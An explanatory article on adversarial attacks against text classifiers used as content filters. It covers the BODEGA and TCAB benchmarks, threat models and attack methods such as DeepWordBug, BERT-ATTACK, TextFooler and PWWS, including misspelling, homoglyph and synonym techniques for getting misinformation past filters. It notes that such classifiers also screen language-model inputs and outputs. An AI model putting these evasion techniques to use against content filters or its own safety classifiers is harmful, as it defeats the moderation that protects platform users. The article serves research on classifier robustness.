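# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers used as content filters, and how combinations of attacks are evaluated

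## What does it mean to evade a content filter?

A content filter is software that a platform uses to decide automatically whether to publish a text, block it or send it to a human reviewer. Social networks and mail providers use such filters against spam, abuse, hate speech, propaganda and false news. Many filters rely on a text classifier, a program that assigns a text to a class such as "credible" or "non-credible". An adversarial attack on a text classifier is an attempt to change its decision by altering the text without changing the message a human reader gets. To learn how easily the author of a blocked text could get it past a filter, researchers run these attacks on classifiers they have trained themselves.

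Suppose that someone wants to cause panic with an invented nuclear accident and posts the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" The platform's filter blocks the post, so the author changes "approaching" to "coming", which leaves the meaning the same for readers. If the classifier now rates the headline as credible, the author has evaded the filter by changing one word. *ERINIA* (Przybyła and Saggion, 2023), which outlines a research project in Barcelona on this problem, includes an earlier version of this hypothetical example in which the dust comes from the Mediterranean. It also lists what a platform might do about such a story: recommend articles that debunk it, discourage users from sharing it, or ban the people who spread it. The platform can't do any of these automatically unless the classifier also recognises the story in its new wording.

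### From a score to a decision

For a text x, the classifier computes a score s(x) for how likely the text is to belong to the class that the filter should catch. The operator sets a threshold t, commonly 0.5, and the decision f(x) is 1 (non-credible) if s(x) is greater than t and 0 (credible) otherwise. The platform may block everything above the threshold, or block only the texts with the highest scores and refer those with middling scores to a person. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6 on Robustness of Credibility* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that large platforms increasingly use machine learning to replace human moderators as well as to support them. Similar classifiers also screen the inputs and outputs of large language models.

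An old and simple kind of filter makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, studied spam filters of the "naive Bayes" type. Such a filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and how often in legitimate mail, and adds up what the words of a new message contribute:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

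Words that are more common in spam raise the sum, and words that are more common in ordinary mail lower it. The sum doesn't depend on word order or the message's overall meaning. A spammer can therefore leave the sales pitch unchanged and add words common in ordinary mail until the sum drops below the threshold.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that blocking a legitimate mail is 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as letting a spam mail through. With the values they used, the filter should block a mail only if the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5, 50.5 or 500.5 to one, which corresponds to a probability of about 85%, 98% or 99.8%. On a collection of 481 spam mails and 2,412 legitimate ones, none of them tampered with, naive Bayes missed 94 spam mails at the first setting, 124 at the second and 165 at the third. Setting the threshold high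 to protect legitimate mail also helps the attacker, who then has to lower a message's spam score by less to get it through.

Neural classifiers, which have largely displaced naive Bayes in this research, also compare a score with a threshold, but nobody can trace how they compute that score word by word. BODEGA, a benchmark from the ERINIA project, tests attacks on misinformation classifiers. In one test, a small neural network for recognising propaganda received a sentence about the Trump administration's dealings with Russia that began "Despite the hysteria of the left". It classed the sentence as propaganda with 94.76% certainty. An attack program tried 26 rewordings, and when it replaced "Despite" with "Given", the network returned "no propaganda" with 54.65% certainty. The propaganda score had dropped from about 0.95 to about 0.45, just under the threshold.

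### The definition of an adversarial example

Let x be a text, y its true label (1 for non-credible, 0 for credible) and f the classifier under attack, which the literature calls the victim. The attack turns x into an altered text x*. The altered text is an adversarial example if it meets two conditions:

- f(x*) ≠ f(x): the classifier's decision changes;
- x* is so close to x in meaning that y is still its true label.

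Anyone who can submit x* to the classifier can check the first condition. The second requires a judgement about meaning, and since nobody can read every candidate that an attack program produces, researchers usually use an automatic similarity measure instead. The definition also covers some changes that are useless to a real author, such as one that makes the classifier flag a false claim it had wrongly passed.

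*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". They are "worst-case" because the attacker searches for the change that does the most damage, unlike someone who makes a random typing error. "Small" is more open to dispute. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal. The smallest change that flips a decision shows how unstable a classifier is, but an attacker has no reason to stop there and will use the changes open to him to push the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer as high as he can. The "Given" sentence only narrowly passed the filter, so an author who wanted to be safe would have kept editing it.

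An author trying to evade a filter can change a text only so far before it stops serving its purpose. Dalvi and colleagues model this limit as a cost, since a spammer will not alter his emails so much that they no longer help to sell the product. Someone who spreads a rumour faces the same limit, because a headline that no longer frightens anybody has failed even if the filter lets it through.

### Why text is harder to alter than an image

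The term "adversarial example" comes from work on pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated an image as a list x of m pixel values between 0 and 1 and looked for the smallest change r that makes a network see a chosen wrong class l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

They could solve this only approximately, but that was enough. The average change across 64 photographs was about 0.0065 per pixel, too little for a viewer to notice, and the classifier labelled all the altered pictures they published as "ostrich". An experiment with handwritten digits showed how much the search matters. A classifier was still right 51% of the time when random noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. Changes about one sixteenth as large, optimised against the classifier, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

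Text has no equivalent of r. A pixel can become one per cent darker, but no word lies one per cent of the way from "approaching" to "coming". The smallest possible edit is a single character, and readers can usually see it unless the new character is a homoglyph, which looks like the original but has a different code, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". The mathematics that guides the search in images also works less well for text, since a step in the best direction generally ends at a point that does not correspond to any text. Most attacks on text instead try out separate edits from a set of options. Przybyła and Saggion put the number of ways to make k word replacements in a text of N words, with a dictionary of V words, at (V·N)ᵏ. For a headline of ten words and a dictionary of 30,000, that gives 300,000 possibilities for one replacement and 90 billion for two, nearly all of them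 nonsense.

The size of an edit also doesn't reliably show how much it changes the meaning. Adding "not" before "approaching" turns the false alarm into a reassurance. Changing a year or surname can make a true claim false, whereas a long partisan article will keep its slant after losing a dozen words. Even the propaganda example is not clear-cut, because "given" and "despite" are not synonyms. The label arguably still applies, since the sentence keeps "the hysteria of the left", but its logic has changed.

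### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker can find out about the classifier. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into the training data, the features the classifier measures, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters (the "weights" of a neural network).

In a white-box attack, the attacker has all of these and can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score most. Few attackers of a commercial service have this much access. According to the American standards agency NIST (2025), researchers study white-box attacks to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

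In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit texts and observe the classifier's outputs, but knows little or nothing else about it. Biggio and Roli caution that attackers are hardly ever completely ignorant. Someone who attacks a spam filter knows that it filters spam, has a fair idea of what mail it was trained on, and must have some notion of which edits could matter.

Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks, but definitions vary. In the typical case that Biggio and Roli describe, the attacker knows the kind of classifier but has to collect their own training data. BODEGA gives the attacker more information: the classifier's decision and score for any text they submit, a general description of its architecture, and its training data, but not its weights.

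BODEGA rejects both the white-box and black-box settings as unrealistic for a social network. The white-box setting is unrealistic because platforms do not usually publish their models and probably update them often to keep up with the news. The black-box setting assumes that nothing about a model ever leaks, but developers across the field build on the same few pretrained language models, so an outsider can often guess the design. This is a good reason to let the attacker know the architecture but a weaker reason to reveal the model's scores, and BODEGA concedes that platforms currently reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation. BODEGA also lets the attacker submit any number of texts, which a real service might well prevent.

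An attacker without such access can train a surrogate classifier, attack it, and hope that the altered texts also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues gave the first sign that this might work for deep networks. They altered images of digits to defeat one classifier and fed them to others, which got between 2% and 87% of them wrong, depending on the pair of classifiers. An attacker therefore cannot count on altered examples transferring.

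Everything so far concerns evasion, which takes place after training, when the classifier is in use and the attacker can change only his own text. NIST uses "poisoning", by contrast, only for attacks during training, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, or tampers with the model itself, so that the classifier makes mistakes that benefit him. A filter that retrains on what users post can be vulnerable to both kinds of attack. Studies of evasion normally leave out this possibility. Dalvi and colleagues, for example, assumed that nobody had tampered with their training set.

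### From spam to misinformation

Biggio and Roli trace this field to spam filtering, a decade before the discovery of adversarial images, where many papers say it began. By 2004 spammers had learned to insert innocent words into their emails and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, and they found new tricks each time the filters caught up. Dalvi and colleagues described this as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and computed the adversary's best move. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each email, naive Bayes missed all 481 spam emails, up from 94 without the attack. When the adversary could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms, it missed 408. A filter designed to anticipate these attacks reduced the misses to 93 and 164, respectively. That improvement relied heavily on the strong assumption that each side knows the other's costs and the adversary knows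 the original filter completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, soon called such perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied attackers who have to work out the classifier.

Nonlinear classifiers can also be evaded, although researchers hoped for some years that more complex classifiers would resist attacks better than these simple additive ones. In 2013 the developers of a detector for malicious PDF files reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it, and they credited the detector's nonlinear design. Biggio and Roli recount that they used the gradient to design an attack for nonlinear classifiers and found that classifiers of this type were vulnerable too. The earlier attack had suited linear classifiers and was too simple to test the detector properly. Evaluators therefore cannot tell from a low success rate alone whether the classifier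 is strong or the attack is weak.

Szegedy and colleagues reached a similar result the same year while studying what neural networks learn, rather than how spammers evade filters. Their pictures prompted the research that made the subject famous, though work on language came later. In 2017 a competition called Build It Break It invited teams to find sentences that would defeat language-processing systems. Only four teams of "breakers" attacked sentiment analysis and one attacked question answering, and most made their changes by hand. Many automatic attacks on neural text classifiers appeared from about 2018.

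Tests of misinformation detectors also started with manual edits. Nearly every study then used its own data, classifier and attack, so nobody could tell which attack was strongest or which detector was weakest. BODEGA, first published in 2023, was an attempt to make such comparisons possible. In 2024 Przybyła and colleagues used it as the basis for InCrediblAE, a competition in which six teams attacked the same classifiers. They justified the competition by arguing that ordinary ones score a classifier on a fixed set of texts, while a malicious author whose text is rejected is likely to rewrite it and try again.

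## On which texts and classifiers are attacks tested?

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) presents BODEGA, which provides the labelled texts and freely runnable classifiers that researchers need to compare attacks. The texts come from four published collections, with each text labelled as credible (0) or non-credible (1). InCrediblAE, a competition run as Task 6 of the CheckThat! lab at the CLEF 2024 conference, used the same four collections and added a fifth, a previously unreleased set of tweets about COVID-19.

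| Domain | One text | Label 1 means | Training | Attack | Development | Share with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | News article | The outlet is hyperpartisan | 60,235 | 400 | 3,600 | 50.00% |
| Propaganda | Sentence | It contains a propaganda technique | 12,675 | 416 | 3,320 | 29.42% |
| Fact checking | Claim with evidence | The evidence refutes the claim | 172,763 | 405 | 19,010 | 51.27% |
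| Rumours | Twitter thread | The first post is a rumour | 8,694 | 415 | 2,070 | 32.68% |
| COVID-19 | Tweet | It supports a known false claim | 1,130 | 595 | 0 | 42.55% |

### What the labels mean

The news classifier receives the full text of an article and no outside sources, so its prediction has to depend on style. Its labels come from journalists at BuzzFeed and MediaBiasFactCheck.com, who rated outlets rather than articles. Every article from an outlet they considered hyperpartisan, whether left-wing or right-wing, has label 1. One of these, from the blog Crooks and Liars, is a tirade against Fox News and its coverage of a hearing on Obamacare. An article with label 0, from the Albuquerque Journal, reports that Syria will miss a deadline for giving up chemical weapons.

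In those two cases the style fits the label, but a hyperpartisan site can also publish a sober report, which gets label 1 too. Lee, Liu and Fung (2019) treated the labels as noisy in *Team yeon-zi at SemEval-2019 Task 4*, their entry in the competition that this corpus comes from. Their system, designed to reduce the effect of this noise, reached 75.8% accuracy on individually labelled articles. The noise also affects how attacks are scored. If an attack gets a mild article from a hyperpartisan site past the victim classifier, the benchmark counts an evasion, even though a reader might consider the new label correct.

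In the propaganda domain, each text is a single sentence. Professional annotators had gone through 371 newspaper articles and marked the words that use any of 14 techniques, such as name-calling, flag-waving or the straw-man fallacy. Przybyła and colleagues split the articles into sentences and gave label 1 to each sentence with at least one marked word. One such sentence asks what could justify another American war in a region where the earlier ones left the country "bleeding, bankrupt, divided and disillusioned", which the annotators had marked as flag-waving. A sentence with label 1 need not be false. The label also doesn't record which words were marked, so an attack may replace exactly those words. If it replaces an insult with a neutral word and the classifier then labels the sentence as non-propaganda, the classifier is arguably right.

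For fact checking, each text consists of a one-sentence claim and passages from Wikipedia. The pairs come from FEVER, a competition in automatic fact checking, whose data record whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is inconclusive. BODEGA leaves out the inconclusive pairs. In one pair with label 1, the claim is that David Bowie sold records only in Jamaica, and the evidence puts his sales at about 140 million worldwide. The classifier only has to detect that the two statements conflict, which requires no prior knowledge of Bowie.

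BODEGA's rumour domain uses Twitter threads about six events, including the Boston marathon bombings and the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Each thread's first post and replies are joined into one long text. A rumour here is information that spreads without a reliable source, and some rumours later prove true. A thread that opens with the French interior minister's statement that three gunmen took part in the *Charlie Hebdo* attack is labelled 0 (credible), while one that opens with unspecified "reports" of the suspects' deaths is labelled 1 (rumour). The label concerns only the sourcing of the first post, so the first thread counts as credible even though one reply calls for the destruction of all mosques, which a hate speech filter ought to catch.

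In their overview of InCrediblAE, Przybyła and colleagues say that experts assigned the rumour labels. The BODEGA paper states more precisely that the dataset's creators labelled a core of threads by hand, then added others automatically because their wording was similar. A thread can therefore count as a rumour because it resembles one, even if nobody checked its source. This probably makes classifiers look slightly more accurate than they are, since they also rely on wording.

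In the COVID-19 task, a tweet gets label 1 if it supports a particular false claim about the disease, and label 0 if it contradicts the claim, questions it, merely comments on it or has nothing to do with it. Przybyła and colleagues give the example of the false claim that N95 masks stop few if any virus particles. A tweet that dismisses masks as "a fashion statement" has label 1. Another has label 0 because it says N95 masks block 95% of tiny particles, although it also claims that surgical masks can't stop the spread. A tweet with label 0 may therefore still mislead readers about something other than the given claim. The organisers describe the corpora in general as expert-annotated, but they don't say who labelled these tweets.

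### Which parts the attacker may alter

BODEGA lets the attacker change anything in the text that the classifier receives. This is reasonable for news, propaganda and tweets, because the author writes the whole text. In fact checking, however, the attacker can rewrite the Wikipedia passages as well as the claim, and in rumour detection the attacker can rewrite other people's replies. Przybyła and colleagues justify this by pointing out that users write all of this material and an attacker can influence it to some degree.

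An author has some control over the Wikipedia passages and Twitter threads that a filter reads, but the tests give him more. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but to get a claim past a filter this way, he would have to find out which passage the platform uses as evidence, change it and hope that no other editor reverted the change. In a Twitter thread, he can add replies from other accounts but can't reword what strangers have posted.

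Changing the evidence can also change the correct answer. If an attack removed the mention of worldwide sales from the Bowie passage, the evidence might no longer refute the claim that he sold records only in Jamaica. In that case, a victim classifier that changed its decision would be correct.

### Training, attack and development sets

Papers in this field often say that they test attacks on annotated examples. In BODEGA, the annotations are of the original texts, not the altered ones. The attack set comes from the same labelled corpora as the training set, but the victim classifier has not trained on it. The attacker may see the training, development and attack sets, and tries to alter each text in the attack set so that the victim changes its decision. The altered text keeps the original's label on the assumption that its meaning has not changed.

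In BODEGA, an untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the victim's decision in either direction, so the text's true label does not matter. A targeted attack is restricted to non-credible texts that the victim has correctly flagged, which leaves few texts in some domains. If the share of non-credible texts (label 1) among the 416 propaganda sentences matches that of the whole corpus, about 122 sentences qualify, minus those the victim missed.

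Training data includes altered texts only when someone is deliberately making the classifier more resistant to attacks. The InCrediblAE organisers did this for one of the classifiers under attack, a RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT, described below), which they kept secret until a week before the deadline.

How the held-out texts differ from the training texts depends on the domain:

- For propaganda, only the competition's training articles were public, so Przybyła and colleagues set aside 20% of them at random. Since they drew whole articles, no article has sentences on both sides of the split.
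- For fact checking, the labels of the official test set are not public, so they used FEVER's own development set in its place.
- For rumours, they held out all threads about *Charlie Hebdo* and trained the victims on the other five events.

The rumour split is the hardest and the closest to a platform's situation when news breaks, because the classifier has to label posts about an event that is not in its training data.

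BODEGA limits each attack set to around 400 texts because some attacks need a lot of computation, and keeps the remaining test texts as a development set for future use. InCrediblAE's five attack sets contain 2,231 texts in total. Six teams and two older reference methods each attacked three victims on all of these texts, so the organisers evaluated 53,544 altered texts. With 400 texts, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between attacks in one domain may be due to chance.

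### The victim classifiers

The smallest victim is a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads a text once forwards and once backwards. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by 32 numbers. The forward and the backward pass each summarise the text in 128 numbers. A final layer turns the combined 256 numbers into two values, z₀ for "credible" and z₁ for "non-credible", and the softmax function converts these into a score between 0 and 1:

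s(x) = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

For the sentence about "the hysteria of the left", z₁ exceeded z₀ by about 2.9 before the attack and was about 0.19 below it afterwards. Every victim classifier in BODEGA returns its score along with its decision, so the attacker can tell whether an edit helped even if the decision hasn't changed.

The BiLSTM has about a million parameters and learns each task from scratch. BERT had already learned to predict hidden words from their context in a large body of text, and Przybyła and colleagues then fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on the labelled examples. They used the "base" version, which has about 110 million parameters, but their table lists it with 340 million, the size of the "large" version. This error hardly affects the order of the victims by size, but it matters for anyone who plots robustness against exact parameter counts.

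Both attacked classifiers treat capital and lowercase letters alike and process only the first 512 tokens of a text, so the end of a long news article does not affect the decision.

The two largest victims are versions of Gemma, a generative language model from Google, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. To save computing power, the researchers fine-tuned them with QLoRA, which stores the model's existing weights at reduced precision and trains only a small number of additional ones. InCrediblAE used only the BiLSTM, BERT and the hardened RoBERTa as victims.

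### How good the victims are

A robustness test is of limited use if the victim is a poor classifier to begin with. Przybyła and colleagues measure the victims on unaltered texts by their F-score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged texts that are truly non-credible) with recall R (the share of non-credible texts that the classifier flags):

F = 2PR / (P + R)

A program that flags every text is a useful baseline. Its recall is 1 and its precision is p, the share of non-credible texts, so its F-score is 2p / (1 + p). The last column of the table below shows this value, calculated from the class shares above. The comparison assumes that the published F-scores refer to label 1, as is usual.

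| Domain | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Propaganda | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Fact checking | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

By this measure, the BiLSTM is hardly better at recognising propaganda than a program that flags every sentence, and even the best news classifier beats such a program by only 0.11. Noisy labels may partly explain the weak results on news. Fact checking is the only domain where the larger models look accurate enough that a platform might trust them to act alone. In the other domains, an attack may change many decisions partly because the victim's confidence in them was already low. The InCrediblAE overview gives no F-scores for the COVID-19 domain, where the victims had only 1,130 training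 texts.

Larger models are not always better. At least one Gemma model beats BERT in every domain, but neither does so in all four. BERT is clearly better than the BiLSTM, which Przybyła and colleagues attribute to the knowledge BERT gained in pretraining. They argue that this knowledge matters most where labelled data is scarce. Their figures don't support that argument, since BERT's lead is largest (0.18) in fact checking, the domain with by far the most training texts. A likelier explanation for that lead is that comparing a claim with evidence is hard to learn from scratch, even with many examples.

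### TCAB, a collection of finished attacks

BODEGA supplies original texts for its users to attack, while *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) provides the results of attacks already run. It contains 1,504,607 altered texts that changed a classifier's decision and 909,987 unaltered ones. Asthana, Xie and colleagues wanted to train programs that recognise whether a text has been altered and by which method, because they expected many attackers to use a ready-made tool instead of writing their own.

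The texts come from six datasets, none of them about misinformation. Three are for sentiment analysis and consist of tweets about climate change and two sets of film reviews. The other three are for detecting abuse, which is closer to content filtering, and contain comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, tweets with terms from a hate-speech lexicon, and reader comments from news sites. Asthana and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained language model, on each dataset. They then ran twelve attacks, counting two implementations of TextBugger separately. Two of the twelve need full access to the classifier's weights, which BODEGA would not allow.

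TCAB attacked only texts that the classifier had classified correctly and, in the abuse datasets, only toxic ones. Few people want a filter to block a harmless comment, although the paper mentions an attacker who tricks someone else into posting text that gets that person banned. This selection corresponds to BODEGA's targeted attacks, but TCAB allowed at most 500 queries per text, whereas BODEGA set no limit. Attacks succeeded 61% of the time against XLNet, 63% against BERT and 66% against RoBERTa.

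TCAB includes only successful attacks, so its altered texts can't be used alone to measure how robust a classifier is. Some of them also aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they no longer fit their original labels. One attack changed a classifier's output on a film review by replacing "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", and human raters found many other texts with this problem. The attack methods are also unevenly represented. On the climate tweets, DeepWordBug, which misspells words, contributed about 80,900 texts, while one version of TextBugger contributed about 6,300.

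These flaws matter less for recognising attacks. A detector that Asthana and colleagues trained on the collection distinguished altered from unaltered texts with 91.7% accuracy on average. It identified the right method 66.7% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing among the eleven methods and "unaltered". To keep the test fair, they never split alterations of the same original between the training and test data.

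## How does an attack find a text the classifier gets wrong?

Most automatic attacks submit many altered versions of a text to the classifier and watch how the score moves. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, took 16 published attacks apart and described each as a combination of four components, which researchers can mix freely in the accompanying software library:

- The goal function defines success. In an untargeted attack on a filter, the goal is f(x*) ≠ f(x).
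- The transformation lists the versions that one permitted edit can produce, for example every version in which a synonym replaces one word.
- The constraints rule out versions that differ too much from the original, for example because a verb has taken the place of a noun.
- The search method decides which versions to submit to the classifier and which of them to edit further.

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of attacks that edit individual tokens, accordingly treats each attack as a constrained search problem. If T(x) contains all the texts that permitted edits can produce from x, and C₁ to Cₘ are the constraints, the attacker has to

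find x* ∈ T(x) such that f(x*) ≠ f(x) and C₁(x, x*), …, Cₘ(x, x*) all hold

In an example from Morris and colleagues, a BERT classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100% confidence. The transformation replaced a word with a near-synonym, and the constraints required the same part of speech and a similar overall meaning.

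Eight of the 16 attacks use greedy search with word importance ranking. Each attack measures how much each word contributes to the classifier's score, then edits the words in order, starting with the one that contributes most. The search is "greedy" because it keeps whichever edit helps most at each step and never undoes it. These eight attacks differ mainly in the edits they make.

### Changing characters

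*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which misspells the words that most affect the classifier's output. It can swap two adjacent letters ("Team" becomes "Taem"), replace a letter ("Texm"), delete one ("Tem") or insert one ("Tezam"). Its constraint is a limit on the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. A swap counts as two edits, and each of the other changes counts as one.

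To choose the words, Gao and colleagues tried several ways of measuring importance. The simplest replaces the word xᵢ with a placeholder for "unknown word" and records how far the score F for the original class falls:

R(xᵢ) = F(x₁ … xᵢ … xₙ) − F(x₁ … unknown … xₙ)

Another, the "temporal tail score", looks only at the end of the text, with and without the word:

T(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ)

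The choice of which words to misspell greatly affected how well the attack worked. With a limit of 30 edits per text, misspelling random words reduced the accuracy of a word-based recurrent network by 7% of its original value, averaged over eight datasets, while misspelling the words with the highest tail scores reduced it by 68%.

Thirty edits is a lot for a short text, though. The news items in one of the eight datasets average about 41 words, so the attack could misspell nearly three quarters of the words in an item. The published algorithm also keeps editing until it reaches its limit, even if the classifier has already changed its decision. The result on spam is more impressive, because the attack changed only about 16% of the words in emails averaging 190 words, and the network's accuracy still fell from 96.4% to 25.8%.

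Misspellings disrupt this kind of network because it looks words up in a dictionary. Each word in the dictionary has its own vector, a list of numbers that represents it, while all other words share one vector for "unknown". There are about eight billion possible strings of seven letters, and such a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 entries, so a random misspelling almost never produces another listed word. The network then receives the same "unknown" vector for "Taem" as for "Texm", so the score loses whatever "Team" contributed. This fits Gao and colleagues' further findings that neither the type of misspelling nor the size of the dictionary, which they varied from 5,000 to 20,000 words, made much difference.

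That explanation doesn't apply directly to the victims in BODEGA. Its BiLSTM and BERT both use BERT's tokeniser, which breaks a rare word into shorter pieces instead of discarding it. The classifier therefore receives a misspelled word as several pieces, each with a vector learned largely from other words. These pieces probably preserve little of the original word's meaning, although a classifier could in principle learn to recognise the combination. The attack can also work when the classifier's dictionary has no gaps. Gao and colleagues attacked a network that reads individual characters and so has no unknown words, and it lost 49% of its accuracy on average when they chose the words with the first measure.

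Misspellings seem less likely to change the decisions of larger language models. In the fact-checking results of Przybyła and colleagues, DeepWordBug changed 58% of the BiLSTM's decisions and 53% of BERT's, but only 9% and 6% of those of the two Gemma models. This may be because the Gemma models were pretrained on far more text with spelling mistakes, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

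Homoglyphs and split words can also keep the classifier from recognizing a familiar word. If a Cyrillic "а" replaces the Latin letter, the word no longer matches its dictionary entry. A space or punctuation mark inside a word breaks it into tokens that may never have appeared in that context in the training data, though readers easily put the word back together. Morris and colleagues treat homoglyph substitution as a transformation, so researchers can combine it with any constraint and search method.

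### Replacing words: BERT-ATTACK

The attack that changed "Despite" to "Given" in BODEGA's propaganda sentence works on whole words. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, built it on the idea of turning BERT against classifiers derived from BERT. Since the original BERT is a masked language model, trained to guess hidden words, it can also suggest words that would fit in a given place. The attack has four steps:

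1. It hides each word wᵢ in turn behind a mask, submits the sentence S to the victim and records how much the victim's output o for the correct class drops: I(wᵢ) = o(S) − o(S with wᵢ masked). The larger the drop, the more important the word.
2. It runs the complete sentence through the original BERT once and takes the K likeliest words for every position as candidates.
3. It starts with the most important word and submits the sentence with each candidate in its place. As soon as one of them changes the decision, the attack ends.
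4. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowered the output most and moves on to the next word. It gives up when it reaches a preset percentage of the words.

The attack masks words only to rank them. In step 2, it leaves every word visible. Li and colleagues explain why with the example "I like the cat." If "cat" were masked, "dog" would fit just as well, but a model that can see "cat" is more likely to suggest a word close to it in meaning. Leaving the words visible also saves time, because a single run of BERT produces the candidates for all positions.

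In BODEGA's propaganda example, BERT-ATTACK changed a BiLSTM's decision by replacing one word, "Despite", with "Given". The sentence has 23 words, and the program tested 26 versions of it. BODEGA doesn't say what these versions were. If the count includes the masked ones, 23 of them were used for the ranking, and "Given" was at the latest the third replacement submitted. "Despite" was probably at the top of the ranking, because the program would normally have left a replacement at any word it tried earlier. A reader asked which word makes the sentence propaganda would more likely point to "hysteria", which the attack didn't change.

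Ranking the words by importance makes the attack clearly more effective. On a task in which the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, Li and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT from 85.1% to 7.9% by starting with the most important words. Accuracy fell only to 20.2% when they took the words in random order, and to 27.2% when they started with the least important. They also attacked a fake news classifier on articles averaging 885 words. Replacing 1.1% of the words, or about ten per article, cut its accuracy from 97.8% to 15.5% and took an average of 1,558 queries per article.

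Rare words are slow to replace because BERT splits them into pieces and proposes candidates for each piece separately. If a word has three pieces and each has 50 candidates, the attack would have to compare 125,000 combinations. BODEGA turns this comparison off because it was too slow on long documents.

A greater weakness is that a word can fit the context without meaning the same as the original. For example, "good" and "bad" fit in most of the same places. Li and colleagues use a synonym dictionary to filter out antonyms, but only in sentiment tasks, and they concede that the remaining candidates can still include antonyms and irrelevant words. In one of their examples, "i highly recommend it" became "i inordinately recommend it", and the classifier's output for the film review changed from positive to negative. The new phrase is odd, but most readers would still understand that the reviewer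 liked the film.

### Other sources of replacement words

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) had presented a similar attack, TextFooler, a year earlier. TextFooler ranks words by deleting them one at a time, then skips function words such as "the" and "when". For each remaining word, it finds up to 50 synonyms using word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. The cosine similarity between a synonym's vector and the original word's vector, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, has to exceed 0.7. TextFooler discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to a sentence encoder, a network that represents a whole sentence as one vector. If several candidates change the classifier's decision, TextFooler picks the one that best preserves the sentence's meaning, whereas BERT-ATTACK takes the first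 one that works.

These checks are stricter than BERT-ATTACK's. However, Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler compares each new version with the original text, while their printed algorithm compares it with the latest altered version. Under the printed algorithm, many small changes could each pass the check but together take the text far from the original.

TextFooler's word vectors also don't depend on context. The word "left" has the same vector whether it refers to a political camp or is the past tense of "leave", so some of its synonyms will be wrong for any given sentence. Li and colleagues attribute BERT-ATTACK's better results to BERT's ability to use context. On the fake news articles, TextFooler replaced 11.7% of the words, about ten times as many as BERT-ATTACK, and used 4,403 queries per article. The classifier's accuracy was still higher under TextFooler (19.3%) than under BERT-ATTACK.

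Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English vocabulary. They ruled out misspellings because a spell checker placed in front of the classifier could easily remove them. Their attack, PWWS, finds the synonym for each word that lowers the score for the correct class most, and records the drop as ΔPᵢ. It also measures each word's saliency Sᵢ, which is the drop when "unknown" replaces the word. It then replaces words in descending order of

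Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ

where the softmax function converts the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. A word comes early in the order if the classifier relies on it and one of its synonyms does a lot of damage.

On film reviews, this order reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network from 86.55% to 5.50%, with 3.8% of the words replaced. When Ren and colleagues used the same synonyms but went through each review from beginning to end, they reduced the accuracy to 10.00% but replaced 15.1% of the words. The order therefore helps mainly by leaving more of the review intact.

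PWWS needs many queries because it tests every synonym of every word before making its first replacement. In Przybyła and colleagues' results on news articles, it needed between 2,022 and 2,071 queries per article against each of the four victim classifiers. BERT-ATTACK can stop early, and its average ranged from 488 queries against the BiLSTM to 1,561 against the larger Gemma model. PWWS also never measures its synonyms again after a replacement, although the effect of one word may depend on the others.

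The published version of PWWS also replaces the name of a person, place or organisation with another of the same type that occurs often in texts of the other classes. Ren and colleagues consider this a slight change in meaning, which is defensible if the classifier only has to sort news by topic, but not if it is used for fact checking. A claim about David Bowie's record sales becomes a different claim if it names another singer, and the new claim may be true.

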